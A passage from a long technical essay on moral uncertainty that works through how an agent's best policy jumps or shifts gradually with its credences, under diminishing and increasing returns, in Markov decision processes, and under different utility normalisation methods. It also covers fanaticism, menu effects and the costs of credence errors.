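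In another variant, the extra squares are antagonistic, meaning that each is better than L or R according to one theory and slightly harmful according to the other. One is worth 1.5 on theory 1 and −0.1 on theory 2, and the other reverses these payoffs. At p = 0.5 both have a combined utility of 0.7, compared with 0.5 for L and R. The robot should therefore use only the antagonistic squares, and when its credence crosses 0.5, each payoff changes by 1.6 instead of 1. It should never use the compromise squares, LR and RL, even if it could reach them. The two payoffs of each compromise square add up to 1.2, compared with 1.4 for each antagonistic square, so LR and RL lie below the line between the antagonistic squares.

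Armstrong originally called such cases "negative-sum", but he corrected the post after a commenter pointed out that the antagonistic squares have a higher total than the compromise squares. His revised explanation is based on the shape of the frontier. If the frontier is rounded, a middle outcome is fairly good on every theory, and small errors in the credences have small effects. If it is flat, middle outcomes are only mixtures of the extremes, and a small error can send the agent to either end. He expects flat frontiers to be more common when theories are opposed than when they merely compete for resources. His example of opposed goals is keeping people happy and negative utilitarianism, which holds that reducing suffering is what matters.

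When two theories are completely opposed, no compromise can help. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) describes an agent whose reward is c · x, where x is how far to the right it is. The agent should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Two opposed theories produce this reward if one values each position at x and the other at −x. If p is the credence in the first theory, the combined utility is p · x − (1 − p) · x, or (2p − 1) · x, so c is 2p − 1 and the best direction switches when p crosses 0.5. All the attainable payoffs lie on a straight line with a slope of −1, and only the agent's range of movement limits the size of the jump.

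### Diminishing returns

When theories compete for resources, whether the frontier is rounded depends on how quickly returns diminish. Armstrong shows this by reducing the value of repeated turns in the same square. After n turns in L, the next one is worth 1/(log n + 1) on theory 1, and turns in R follow the same formula on theory 2. This value falls very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is still about 0.13 after a thousand turns. He also has the robot discount future turns. Without discounting, it would have no best policy, since it would need to spend infinitely many turns in L and then infinitely many in R.

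With these returns, the robot should keep going back to both squares forever, as long as neither credence is zero. Suppose it has 90% credence in theory 1 and has been in L from the start. Its nth turn there adds 0.9/(log n + 1) to its combined utility, while a first turn in R would add 0.1. After about 3,000 turns, a turn in R would add more than another in L. Having to cross the centre delays the move but can't prevent it, because the value of another turn in L keeps falling towards zero.

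Armstrong thinks people's real values have diminishing returns of this kind. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both, so pursuing one value and ignoring the others looks wrong to us. He thinks this is why the robot's behaviour in the original example seems alarming, although it is optimal for linear values.

A budget shows how gradual the change can be. Suppose Alice keeps a share x of her spare money for herself and those close to her, as theory 1 recommends, and gives the remaining 1 − x to distant strangers, as theory 2 recommends. Suppose also that the marginal return, the value of a little more money, is x^(−η) on theory 1 and (1 − x)^(−η) on theory 2. Here η (eta) is positive, and a higher η means that returns diminish faster.

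Alice has found the best split when moving a pound from one side to the other would no longer help. At that point, the two marginal returns are equal once she has weighted them by her credences:

p · x^(−η) = (1 − p) · (1 − x)^(−η).

Rearranging gives

x/(1 − x) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/η).

The ratio of the two shares is therefore the ratio of the credences raised to the power 1/η. When η is 1, x equals p.

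| η | Fall in the marginal return when a share doubles | Share for theory 1 at p = 0.51 | Share for theory 1 at p = 0.60 | Slope at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 0.52 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.98 | Over 0.999 | 100 |

The last column gives 1/η, the rate at which the share changes with the credence when the theories are equally probable. The share is continuous in the credence in every row, even the last, where it rises from 0.02 to 0.98 as the credence goes from 0.49 to 0.51. A smaller change in credence produces a smaller change in the share. As the credence goes from 0.4999 to 0.5001, the share rises only from 0.49 to 0.51. But the difference between a jump and a slope this steep has no practical importance for someone who can't tell whether her credence is 0.49 or 0.51.

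The shape of the frontier explains the steepness. When η is 0.5, the normalised payoffs are √x and √(1 − x), and the frontier is the quarter circle described above. When η is 0.01, an equal split gives a normalised payoff of about 0.503 on each theory, so the frontier bulges only 0.003 beyond the straight line through (0.5, 0.5). A slight tilt of the sliding line can then move the point of contact almost all the way from one end to the other.

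A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could cause a milder version of the original problem. The table suggests that the size of the effect depends on which values of η are confused. At a credence of 0.51, confusing an η of 1 with one of 0.5 would change Alice's share by one percentage point, while confusing 0.1 with 0.01 would change it by 38.

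Under this formula Alice always gives something to each side, because the first penny on either side has an unlimited marginal return. Not all diminishing returns have this effect. Suppose the marginal return on each side falls steadily from 1 for the first pound to 0.5 for the last. Setting the weighted returns equal gives x = 3p − 1. Alice should then give everything away at credences below 1/3 and keep everything above 2/3. Between those credences, the share she keeps should rise in a straight line from 0 to 1. Her policy never jumps, even though she acts wholly on one theory over two thirds of the range of credences.

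### Increasing returns

If returns increase instead, the best policy jumps again. Suppose a share x is worth x² on theory 1 and the rest is worth (1 − x)² on theory 2. An equal split gives only (0.25, 0.25), and the frontier curves inward. Every split is on this frontier, since moving a pound from one side to the other helps on one theory and hurts on the other, but only the two extremes are ever best. The weighted marginal returns are still equal at x = 1 − p, but this is now the worst split. At p = 0.51, its combined utility is about 0.25, compared with 0.51 for giving everything to the more probable theory.

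Alice's best policy still jumps if she can randomise. She could put half of her money on each side and stake each half on a fair double-or-nothing bet, which would raise the expected payoffs from (0.25, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.5). A comment on Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* makes the related point that returns to money generally diminish, especially for someone who can gamble. But fair bets raise the frontier only to the straight line between the extremes, so she should still switch from one end to the other at p = 0.5.

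Engineers meet the same difficulty when they train one system to offer a full range of compromises between several objectives. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, reports that weighted sums approximate non-convex frontiers poorly. Changing the weights in small steps doesn't help, because the points in a dent in the frontier aren't optimal under any weights.

Many causes have increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later, because they have fixed costs. A clinic can't treat anyone until it has a building and a doctor. Suppose each theory favours a cause that achieves nothing with the first fifth of the total budget, and whose payoff then rises with the square root of any further funding. If we scale the payoffs so that the full budget is worth 1, funding a single cause gives (1, 0) or (0, 1). Funding both means paying two fixed costs, and the best combinations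 lie on a quarter circle with radius only 0.866.

| Credence in theory 1 | Best share for theory 1's cause |
|---|---|
| Below 0.366 | 0 |
| 0.366 to 0.634 | Rises gradually from 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Above 0.634 | 1 |

The agent should therefore compromise when she is fairly undecided, and adjust the compromise gradually. As her credence rises past 0.634, the other cause's share jumps from 0.35 to 0, because its benefit no longer justifies its fixed cost. In the graph, a straight segment connects each extreme to the circle. The convex hull bridges every dent this way, so a frontier with both dents and bulges produces gradual changes in some ranges of credence and jumps in others.

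### Sequences of decisions

A policy usually involves many choices over time, and the usual model for these is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions in each state, and probabilities for the state that follows each action. Each theory gives a reward to every action in every state. A policy's payoff on a theory is the expected sum of these rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ once for every turn of delay.

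Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe policies by how often they lead to each action in each state, counting later turns for less. They call this list of frequencies the policy's occupancy measure. A payoff is then just a sum of frequencies multiplied by rewards. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, which is a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, one that never randomises. Because payoffs are linear in the frequencies, the attainable payoffs form a polytope too, as Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*

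With two theories, the frontier of such a polytope is either a single point or a chain of straight line segments. If no policy is best on both theories, a maximising agent in a finite process therefore always jumps at some credence, even if she may randomise in every state. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the matching result that the best attainable value is convex and piecewise linear in the weights. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the effect with two states and two actions. They train policies on several reward functions, and when the angle between two of these functions passes a critical value, the trained policy "snaps to a different endpoint".

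This result doesn't apply to Armstrong's robot with diminishing returns, because the value of a turn depends on how many turns came before. Each count would need its own state, so there would be infinitely many states. The result doesn't apply to Alice's budget either, because she can choose any share. If she could split £100 only in whole pounds, her frontier would have up to a hundred short straight segments instead of a curve, and her best split would change in small jumps.

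Li and colleagues also prove that policies at neighbouring corners "almost surely" differ in only one action in one state. The result holds for discounted processes with finitely many states and actions, in which the agent has some chance of starting in any state. "Almost surely" means that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible rewards and transition probabilities, so choosing these values at random would practically never produce one. Their argument starts from the fact that every point on an edge comes from blending the policies at its ends, state by state. The payoffs of these blends lie on a straight line if the two policies differ in one state, but almost always trace out a curve if they differ in more, and an edge of a polytope can't be curved.

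The theorem makes the frontier much easier to trace. With 8 states and 7 actions, there are 7⁸ (about 5.8 million) deterministic policies, but each has only 8 × 6 = 48 neighbours that choose a different action in exactly one state. An algorithm can therefore find one corner of the frontier and trace the rest by checking neighbours.

Changing a single action can alter everything that comes after it. The original robot is an example if we include travel time and use a discount factor of 0.9. If the robot is in L, going to R takes one turn in the centre, so it should leave only if 0.9 · (1 − p) is greater than p, that is, if p is below 0.474. By the same reasoning, it should leave R only if p is above 0.526. In the centre it is equally far from both, so it should switch direction at p = 0.5.

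| Credence in theory 1 | Action in L | Action in the centre | Action in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.474 | Move right | Move right | Stay |
| 0.474 to 0.5 | Stay | Move right | Stay |
| 0.5 to 0.526 | Stay | Move left | Stay |
| Above 0.526 | Stay | Move left | Move left |

Each row differs from the next in one action, as the theorem predicts. But if the robot starts in the centre, the change at 0.5 determines whether it spends all its remaining turns in L or in R, so its payoffs jump from one extreme to the other. If the robot is equally likely to start in any of the three squares, its average payoffs change by only a third as much, because the change at 0.5 doesn't affect a robot that starts in L or R.

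The exceptions to the theorem also arise more easily than "measure zero" suggests. Suppose Alice decides every month for a year whether to keep that month's spare money or give it away, and the two theories attach the same relative stakes to the choice each time. All twelve decisions then have the same threshold credence. When her credence crosses it, she should change all twelve at once, so the policies at the two ends of the stretch differ in twelve actions. Thresholds would almost never coincide like this if rewards were drawn at random, but they will if the theories treat similar choices alike.

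## How the choice of normalisation moves the switching point

A threshold credence depends on how much is at stake according to each theory, so it also depends on the scale that puts the theories' utilities into a common unit. Rescaling a theory stretches or shrinks the graph of attainable payoffs along that theory's axis. This preserves the graph's straight stretches, corners and dents, so multiplying a theory's utilities by a fixed number can't create or remove a jump. It changes only the slopes, and therefore the credences at which the agent should switch. If we double every utility on theory 1, Armstrong's robot with the two compromise squares should still switch from R to RL, then to LR, then to L as its credence in theory 1 rises, but the thresholds fall from 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625 to about 0.23, 0.33 and 0.45.

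### Five ways to set the scale

Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares five methods of normalising a theory. Each method measures how far apart the available policies are according to the theory, then divides the theory's utilities by that spread. The methods differ only in how they measure this spread.

- *Min–max* uses the gap between the best policy and the worst.
- *Mean–max* uses the gap between the best policy and the average over all policies.
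- *Min–mean* uses the gap between the average and the worst policy.
- *Variance* normalisation uses the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Dividing by it gives every theory a variance of 1.
- *Mean difference* uses the average gap between two policies picked at random.

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) interprets the min–max spread as the most utility an agent would give up to take a decision out of the hands of a nemesis with exactly opposite goals. The mean–max spread is the utility an agent gains by choosing the best option instead of a random one. Armstrong finds mean–max the most appealing of the five because he thinks that moving the outcome from random to best is, in a sense, the whole job of an agent with a single utility function. He sees no comparable meaning in min–mean.

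All five spreads change continuously with the theory's utilities, since a tiny change in the value of each policy can only slightly change the best, the worst, the mean or the typical gap. A spread is zero only if the theory ranks all policies equally. Armstrong leaves such theories out, as they can't affect the choice, so the agent never has to divide by zero. If s₁ and s₂ are the two spreads and u₁ and u₂ are now the raw utilities, the combined utility of a policy is

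p · u₁/s₁ + (1 − p) · u₂/s₂.

The credences don't affect the spreads, so this is still a straight line in p for each policy. The combined utility is therefore continuous in both the utilities and the credences, and the best policy still switches wherever two lines cross at the top. For two policies with raw gaps of Δu and Δv, the threshold odds are

p*/(1 − p*) = (Δv/Δu) · (s₁/s₂).

### Two policies: the stakes disappear

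Suppose the menu contains only policies A and B, and theory 1 ranks A higher while theory 2 ranks B higher. If the gap between the policies under a theory is g, the min–max spread is g and the other four spreads are g/2. Dividing the gap by the spread gives 1 under min–max and 2 under the other four methods, whatever g is. This holds for both theories, so their normalised gaps are equal and p* is 0.5 under all five methods.

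The lottery winner's raw gaps were 990 on the impartial theory and 20 on the family theory, which put the threshold for credence in the impartial theory at about 0.02. Any of the five methods would raise it to 0.5. A winner with a credence of 0.4 in the impartial theory should then give the money to relatives, because the rule has lost the sensitivity to stakes that distinguished it from simply following the more probable theory.

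Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, regards normalising theories to have equal influence as decisively flawed. His example is an agent with equal credence in Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion about taking it easy, based on the film *The Big Lebowski*. Intuitively, the agent should devote far more of her time and money to the poor than to bowling. But if she normalises the theories this way, Dudeism influences her decision as much as Singer's view does.

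### A third policy that nobody would choose

Now suppose there is a third policy, C. The raw utilities of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0 on theory 1, and 0, 1 and 0.9 on theory 2. In Alice's case, A could be keeping her money, B giving it to the best charity and C giving it to a charity that does 90% as much good. C is never the best choice, because B is just as good on theory 1 and better on theory 2.

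The raw gap between A and B is 1 on both theories, so the threshold formula reduces to p* = s₁/(s₁ + s₂). On theory 1 the mean utility is 1/3, so the mean–max spread is 2/3. On theory 2 the mean is 1.9/3, or about 0.633, and the spread is 0.367. The threshold is therefore 0.667/(0.667 + 0.367), or 0.645. The table gives the results for every method, and the last column shows what happens if Alice has ten charities like C instead of one.

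| Method | Spread on theory 1 | Spread on theory 2 | p* between A and B | p* with ten policies like C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean–max | 0.667 | 0.367 | 0.645 | 0.846 |
| Min–mean | 0.333 | 0.633 | 0.345 | 0.091 |
| Variance | 0.471 | 0.450 | 0.512 | 0.522 |
| Mean difference | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose Alice's credence in theory 1 is 0.6 and she uses mean–max. If she can only keep her money (A) or give it to the best charity (B), the threshold is 0.5 and she should keep it. Adding a slightly worse charity (C) raises the threshold to 0.645, so she should give everything to the best one. C raises the average utility on theory 2, which reduces B's lead over the average, so mean–max scales up theory 2's utilities. The combined utility is then 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 for A and 0.4 × 2.73 = 1.09 for B. Under min–mean, adding C has the opposite effect, and at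 a credence of 0.4 it would switch Alice from giving to keeping.

This is a *menu effect*: the threshold moves past a fixed credence, whereas in the jumps described earlier the agent's credence moved past a fixed threshold. An observer who saw Alice suddenly give her money away could not tell which had happened, but the remedies are different. Better evidence about ethics might settle a credence that hovers around a threshold, but it would not stop the threshold from moving whenever a new charity opens.

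Menu effects can also come from a gradual change in the value of a policy that the agent never chooses. If C is worth c on theory 2, the mean–max threshold is 2/(4 − c), which rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.667 as c goes from 0 to 1. At a credence of 0.6, Alice should switch from A to B as c passes 2/3. As Armstrong noted, the best policy can therefore jump when the utilities change as well as when the credences do.

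Min–max and mean difference avoid this problem in the table, but not in general. Mean difference avoids it only because the three gaps between policies happen to add up to 2 on both theories. Listing A twice moves the mean-difference threshold to 0.506. Duplicates and other options between the extremes don't affect min–max, but a new extreme can move its threshold a long way. If C were worth −9 on theory 2, the spread on that theory would be 10 and the min–max threshold would fall to 1/11, or about 0.09. An agent with a credence of 0.4 in theory 1 would then switch from B to A because of a terrible option she would never take. Armstrong doubts that the worst possible outcome should matter at all, and suspects that counting it invites extortion.

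He also reports a general result about methods that never choose a policy when another is better on one theory and no worse on the rest, and that don't let one theory always determine the choice. Every such method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that options nobody would choose can affect the result. Every such method is also vulnerable to lying. In the three-policy example, suppose C is really worth nothing on theory 2, so the mean–max threshold is 0.5. An advocate of theory 2 could get Alice to choose B at a credence of 0.6 by convincing her that C is worth 0.9 on that theory.

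### Cycles, and normalising over more than one menu

Menu effects can also make an agent's choices cyclic. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prove this in an appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, using three theories and three options.

| Option | Theory 1 (credence 0.4) | Theory 2 (0.3) | Theory 3 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
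| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent normalises each menu separately, she should choose whichever of two options has more credence behind it. With the same theories and credences throughout, she should choose Y over X, because theories 1 and 3 favour Y and have a combined credence of 0.7. She should also choose Z over Y, with a credence of 0.7 behind Z, and X over Z, with 0.6 behind X.

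The three philosophers call methods that use only the current menu *narrow*, and prefer *broad* ones, which measure the spread over all the decisions the agent might face, weighted by their prior probabilities. A broad method gives each theory a single scale, so adding a new charity can't change it and choices can't go in circles. It also allows some decisions to matter more than others within a theory. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, and a narrow method doesn't capture that difference. But a broad method can't represent one theory as having higher stakes overall than another, so Baker's complaint about Singer and Dudeism still applies.

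Broad methods are also much harder to use, because the agent has to know roughly where an option ranks among everything she could ever do. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept this, saying they want a criterion for the right choice, not a procedure for making it. But *Moral Uncertainty* tentatively recommends normalising over the options in the current decision, as Baker points out.

### Fixed exchange rates and fanaticism

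An agent could instead use something outside the menu to fix an exchange rate between the theories. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving an extra dollar the same value on every theory, so that far-fetched best and worst cases would not determine ordinary choices. Because some theories may attach no value to money, he proposed using a small share of everything the agent owns. He later noticed a problem with theories that have diminishing returns. If the agent spends less on such a theory's goals, an extra dollar becomes more valuable on that theory, so equalising the dollar's value across theories reduces that theory's weight. The agent should then spend even less on it, and eventually nothing.

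With any exchange rate that doesn't depend on the menu, irrelevant options no longer affect the switching point, but the size of the stakes does again. If theory 2 has k times as much at stake as theory 1, an agent should act on theory 1 only when her credence in it is above k/(k + 1). This threshold is 0.91 when k is 10, 0.99 when k is 100 and 0.999999 when k is a million.

Armstrong's case of the empty universe is an extreme example. On raw numbers, the agent's 1% credence in total utilitarianism already outweighed her 99% credence in average utilitarianism. Armstrong then moves 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of a percentage point from total utilitarianism to exponential utilitarianism, which multiplies average utility by two to the power of the population. He also adds the option of creating ten thousand people with a utility of 0.000001 each. This option is worth 0.000001 on the average view, 0.01 on the total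 view and about 10³⁰⁰⁴ on the exponential view. Multiplied by her credence of 10⁻¹⁰², the exponential value still adds about 10²⁹⁰² to the option's expected value, so the option wins by an enormous margin even though it is almost worthless on both credible theories.

Philosophers also call this swamping by improbable theories with very high stakes *fanaticism*. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate it with a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms. The first contains a visible, collapsed person, and the second has an even chance of containing four people. Entering the first room scores −2 and the second −1 on a utilitarian theory, but −1,000 and −10,000 on a theory of absolute duties to people in visible danger. Even with 99% credence in the utilitarian theory, the first room has the higher expected score, at −11.98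 compared with −100.99. By expected score, the robot should follow the theory of absolute duties whenever its credence in that theory exceeds 1/9,001, or about 0.01%.

One reply is that fanaticism also arises under factual uncertainty. An agent who maximises expected value should hand her wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward, as long as she thinks there is some tiny chance that he can deliver it. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord infer that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker reviews the proposed solutions and doubts that any will work for moral uncertainty.

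- *Put a limit on every theory's utilities.* Total utilitarianism has no such limit, because each additional happy life adds as much as the last. An agent with any credence at all in an unbounded theory still has the problem.
- *Put a limit on how strongly the agent responds to the stakes.* Baker tries replacing each value x with 100 · tanh(x/100), which levels off at 100. In one of his cases this lowers the credence needed to follow a moderate theory instead of a fanatical one from 0.999995 to about 0.95. In another case, one theory has 100,000 at stake and the other 10,000. Both become 100, so the threshold for acting on the theory with more at stake rises from 0.09 to 0.5. An agent with 49% credence in that theory should then ignore it, which seems wrong.
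- *Leave out theories that the agent knows to be false.* For any theory there is another with the same verdicts and the same explanations but much higher stakes. Since the two theories agree about every case, hardly any evidence could show that the one with higher stakes is false.

Normalisation is the other standard reply, and it works well in the empty universe. Under min–max, creating the single happy person scores about 0.99, the thousand people about 0.5 and the ten thousand almost 0. But min–max also gives Dudeism the same stakes as Singer's view. Thresholds near 0.5 protect the agent from improbable theories because they don't depend on the theories' overall stakes, so she can't have that protection without some insensitivity to stakes.

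Szabo and colleagues keep the common scale but change how the agent combines the scores. They prove that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical to the highest degree on their definition. They propose ranking options by a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores, or by the credence-weighted median, which they prove isn't fanatical at all. With two theories, though, the weighted median is just the score from whichever theory has more than half the credence, so the choice still jumps at 0.5. Baker also considers accepting fanaticism. The agent would then have to prioritise research into theories with very high stakes, which he expects to lead her from philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism.

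### The case for variance normalisation

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge normalisation methods by a principle of *equal say*, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the agent does. The principle is open to dispute, because we owe fairness to people rather than theories, and a theory that treats most decisions as trivial need not have as much influence as one that doesn't. The three disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, but they think it is still a good guide when there is no fact of the matter, or when using the true comparison would lead to fanaticism.

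Equal say counts against mean–max and min–mean. Some theories rate most options close to the best and a few as terrible, while others rate most options close to the worst and a few as excellent. Mean–max gives more weight to theories of the first kind, which is how theory 2 gained influence when C was added to the menu. Min–mean gives more weight to theories of the second kind. It is hard to see why reversing a theory's ratings should change its weight.

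Min–max treats mirror images alike, but it can let a theory with very low credence decide what an agent should do. Consider an agent with 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Her remaining 1% is in an absolutist theory that classes every action as either permissible or forbidden. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save her family. If she applies min–max across all possible decisions, the difference between lying and not lying spans the absolutist theory's whole range, while her family's lives are a minute fraction of the utilitarian range. Under min–max, she shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%. The method was supposed to prevent this kind of fanaticism, but it produces it here because the utilitarian theory includes a few extreme possibilities.

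Variance does better because it takes every option into account, and the same article gives two more formal arguments for it. The first begins with a theory that rates all options equally and therefore has no influence. We can plot any theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option's utility. The theories that rate everything equally form a straight line. A theory's distance from that line measures its influence and is proportional to its standard deviation, so theories with equal influence have equal variance. The argument depends on measuring distance in the ordinary way. If distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same reasoning leads to min–max, and if it is the sum of the differences, it leads to a method based on the average distance from the median. The article acknowledges that ordinary distance isn't obviously correct here.

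The second argument uses the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one vote decides an election. Suppose the agent adds a tiny amount of credence to a theory without knowing her other credences. This changes her choice only if it takes her across a threshold. For any two options, the chance of this is proportional to the gap between them on that theory, so giving theories equal chances leads to the mean difference method. But the gain from crossing a threshold is also larger when the gap is larger. Multiplying the chance by the gain gives the gap squared, and the average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance. This argument therefore measures a theory's influence entirely by the jumps it can cause. A commenter on Armstrong's post added a practical advantage: an agent can estimate a variance from a sample of policies, whereas finding the best and worst policies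 may require an impossibly long search.

Armstrong objects that variance and mean difference are sensitive to irrelevant information. Suppose Alice is planning for two equally likely situations. In the first, one action is worth 1 on theory 1 and 0 on theory 2, and the other action reverses these values. In the second, both actions are equally good on theory 1, but on theory 2 one is worth 1 and the other 0. The expected values of her four policies have a standard deviation of 0.25 on theory 1 and 0.354 on theory 2, so the threshold credence in theory 1 for the disputed choice is 0.41.

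Now suppose that in the second situation she will also notice whether the light from a distant star is slightly redder or bluer than expected, with equal probability. The colour doesn't matter on either theory, but she can now plan a separate action for each colour, which gives her eight policies. Many of the new policies get half of the available value on theory 2, so theory 2's standard deviation falls to 0.306 and the threshold rises to 0.45. If her credence is 0.43, Alice should change her mind about the disputed choice because of the star. The min–max and mean–max thresholds are 1/3 with or without the star.

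The objection applies when the agent measures variance over complete policies, as Armstrong does. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's broad method takes the variance within each situation and averages it over situations. In Alice's case this average stays the same when the second situation splits into two identical halves, so the star makes no difference. The table compares the five methods when applied to complete policies.

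| Method | Same scale for a theory and its mirror image | Unaffected by duplicate policies | Unaffected by irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mean–max | No | No | Yes |
| Min–mean | No | No | Yes |
| Variance | Yes | No | No |
| Mean difference | Yes | No | No |

Min–max is the only method with all three properties, although Armstrong calls it the "dumbest" of the five. It also gives the absolutist theory control over whether to lie to the murderer, so these formal properties aren't enough on their own to decide which normalisation to use.

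### Exactly opposed theories

If theory 1 has utility function u and theory 2 is its exact opposite, theory 2's utility function is −u. Min–max, variance and mean difference give both theories the same scale, so the combined utility is (2p − 1) · u, as it was for the agent choosing between left and right. All available policies tie at p = 0.5, and below that the agent should choose the one that is worst according to theory 1. Under mean–max, the reversal can happen at a different credence. For example, if the utilities on theory 1 are 0, 1 and 0.9, it happens at p = 0.367. A third theory would have great influence near the point of reversal. With credences of 0.45 in each of the opposed theories and 0.1 in a third, the opposed theories cancel out if they have the same scale, and the third determines the choice.

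The utility function (2p − 1) · u changes continuously with p, but the preferences it represents don't depend on its scale, so the agent has the same preferences at p = 0.51 as at p = 0.99. At 0.5 the agent becomes completely indifferent, and below 0.5 its preferences are reversed. This appears to violate Armstrong's axiom that the combined preferences should be continuous in the credences. He deals with it through his choice of topology, which determines which preferences count as close to one another. Any utility function can be shrunk towards zero without changing the preferences it represents, so in his topology every set of preferences is arbitrarily close to indifference. A path that reaches indifference therefore counts as continuous there, whatever the preferences on either side, and the axiom holds even though the agent's behaviour reverses.

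### Scales that depend on the credences

The five methods ignore the credences when normalising each theory, but Armstrong's *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019) proposes one that uses them. It is meant to fix mean–max, which depends on what counts as a random policy. If two of three equally likely actions lead to the same outcome, the average gives that outcome double weight, and it also includes policies that are senseless on every theory. The paper replaces the random policy with a *random dictator*, which picks a theory with probability equal to the agent's credence in it and then follows that theory's best policy. A theory's spread is the gap between the value of its best policy and the random dictator's expected value. Duplicate actions no longer affect the spread, and neither does C, since it isn't the best policy on any theory.

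Armstrong's agent uses the random dictator only to set the scale and then maximises as usual, so it can choose an option that is everyone's second choice. He explained this in reply to a commenter who worried that a random dictator would never choose such an option. Suppose there are n equally probable theories, each with its own favourite option, worth 1 on that theory and 0 on the others. A shared second choice is worth 0.5 on every theory. In the same units, the normalised utilities add up to n/2 for the shared option and 1 for each favourite, so the agent chooses the shared option whenever n is more than 2.

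However, a theory's spread is zero when the best policies of all the theories are equally good according to it. Dividing by zero then gives that theory infinite weight. Armstrong accepts that the agent must choose a policy that is best on that theory, and can use the other theories only to break ties.

He was less sure what to do about double counting. Suppose policies A and B are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1) on theories 1 and 2, and the credence in theory 1 is 0.9. The random dictator usually picks A, so the spread is only 0.1 on theory 1, compared with 0.9 on theory 2. Dividing by these spreads multiplies the utilities by 10 and 1.11, and weighting by the credences then gives 9 and 0.11. Theory 1 is nine times as probable but gets 81 times the weight. The threshold between A and B is still 0.5, because the two theories are symmetric there, but the range where a compromise is best shrinks. A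 policy worth 0.7 on both theories would be best at credences from 0.3 to 0.7 under min–max, and only from about 0.40 to 0.60 with the random dictator.

Something similar happens when nine out of ten equally probable theories roughly agree, because each makes the random dictator's result better for the other eight. Armstrong considered correcting for this, perhaps by using the square roots of the credences. He found that all the obvious corrections have continuity problems when a credence approaches zero or when two theories become identical, so the combined utility itself may no longer change smoothly.

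## What a jump costs, and what happens as credences keep moving

Whichever normalisation sets the threshold, an agent whose credence has just crossed it may wonder how much it matters if she carries on as before. If she has been following b and her credence in theory 1 has risen past p*, her loss is the gap in combined utility between the two policies,

(p − p*) · (Δu + Δv).

If policies A and B have payoffs of (1, 0) and (0, 1), both advantages are 1. At p* = 0.5, keeping B loses nothing, because switching to A would gain 1 on theory 1 and lose 1 on theory 2, and the two theories have equal weight. When the credence in theory 1 rises to 0.51, keeping B loses 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 in expected value, although the two policies' payoffs differ by 1 on each theory.

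Someone who must call heads or tails for £1 million has no reason to prefer either call, but a great deal depends on which one is right. Alice is in a similar position near p*. The small loss there shows that she has little reason to agonise over which policy to pick, but her choice still affects whether children sleep under bed nets, and according to one of her two theories it will be a large mistake. The small loss also doesn't settle whether she treats the losing theory fairly.

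The formula also assumes that the agent's scale is correct. When a third policy was available, Alice's threshold was 0.5 under min–max and 0.645 under mean–max. If mean–max is right and she uses min–max at a credence of 0.6, she follows A and keeps her money when she should follow B and give it away. Her choice is then worse by about 0.19 in mean–max units, even if her credence is exactly right.

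### Errors in the credences

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of q but the agent acts on p. If p and q are on the same side of p*, she loses nothing. If they are on opposite sides, she loses |q − p*| · (Δu + Δv), which is at most |q − p| · (Δu + Δv). With A and B, an error of 0.02 therefore loses her at most 0.04, wherever it occurs.

Small errors in credence lose little value only if Δu + Δv is modest. On the lottery winner's raw scales, the sum is 1,010, and giving to charity is best once her credence in the impartial theory exceeds about 0.02. If she ought to have a credence of 0.05 but has 0.01, she would give to relatives. At 0.05, giving to charity is worth 88 and giving to relatives is worth 57.5, so an error of four percentage points loses about a third of the attainable value.

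### When the agent has only a range of credences

Alice may be able to say only that her credence in theory 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. MacAskill and colleagues believe that everything in their book would still hold for imprecise credences like hers. But A's expected choiceworthiness is 0.2 higher than B's at one end of her range and 0.2 lower at the other, so maximising it gives her no single answer, though there are several ways to supply one.

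A permissive rule allows any policy that is best at some credence in the range, so Alice may follow either A or B. If she chooses more than once, the rule can leave her worse off on both theories. Suppose she has B and can swap it for A, losing 0.05 on each theory, then swap back at the same loss. The first swap is best at a credence of 0.6 and the second at 0.4, so the rule allows both. She then has B again but has lost 0.1 on each theory.

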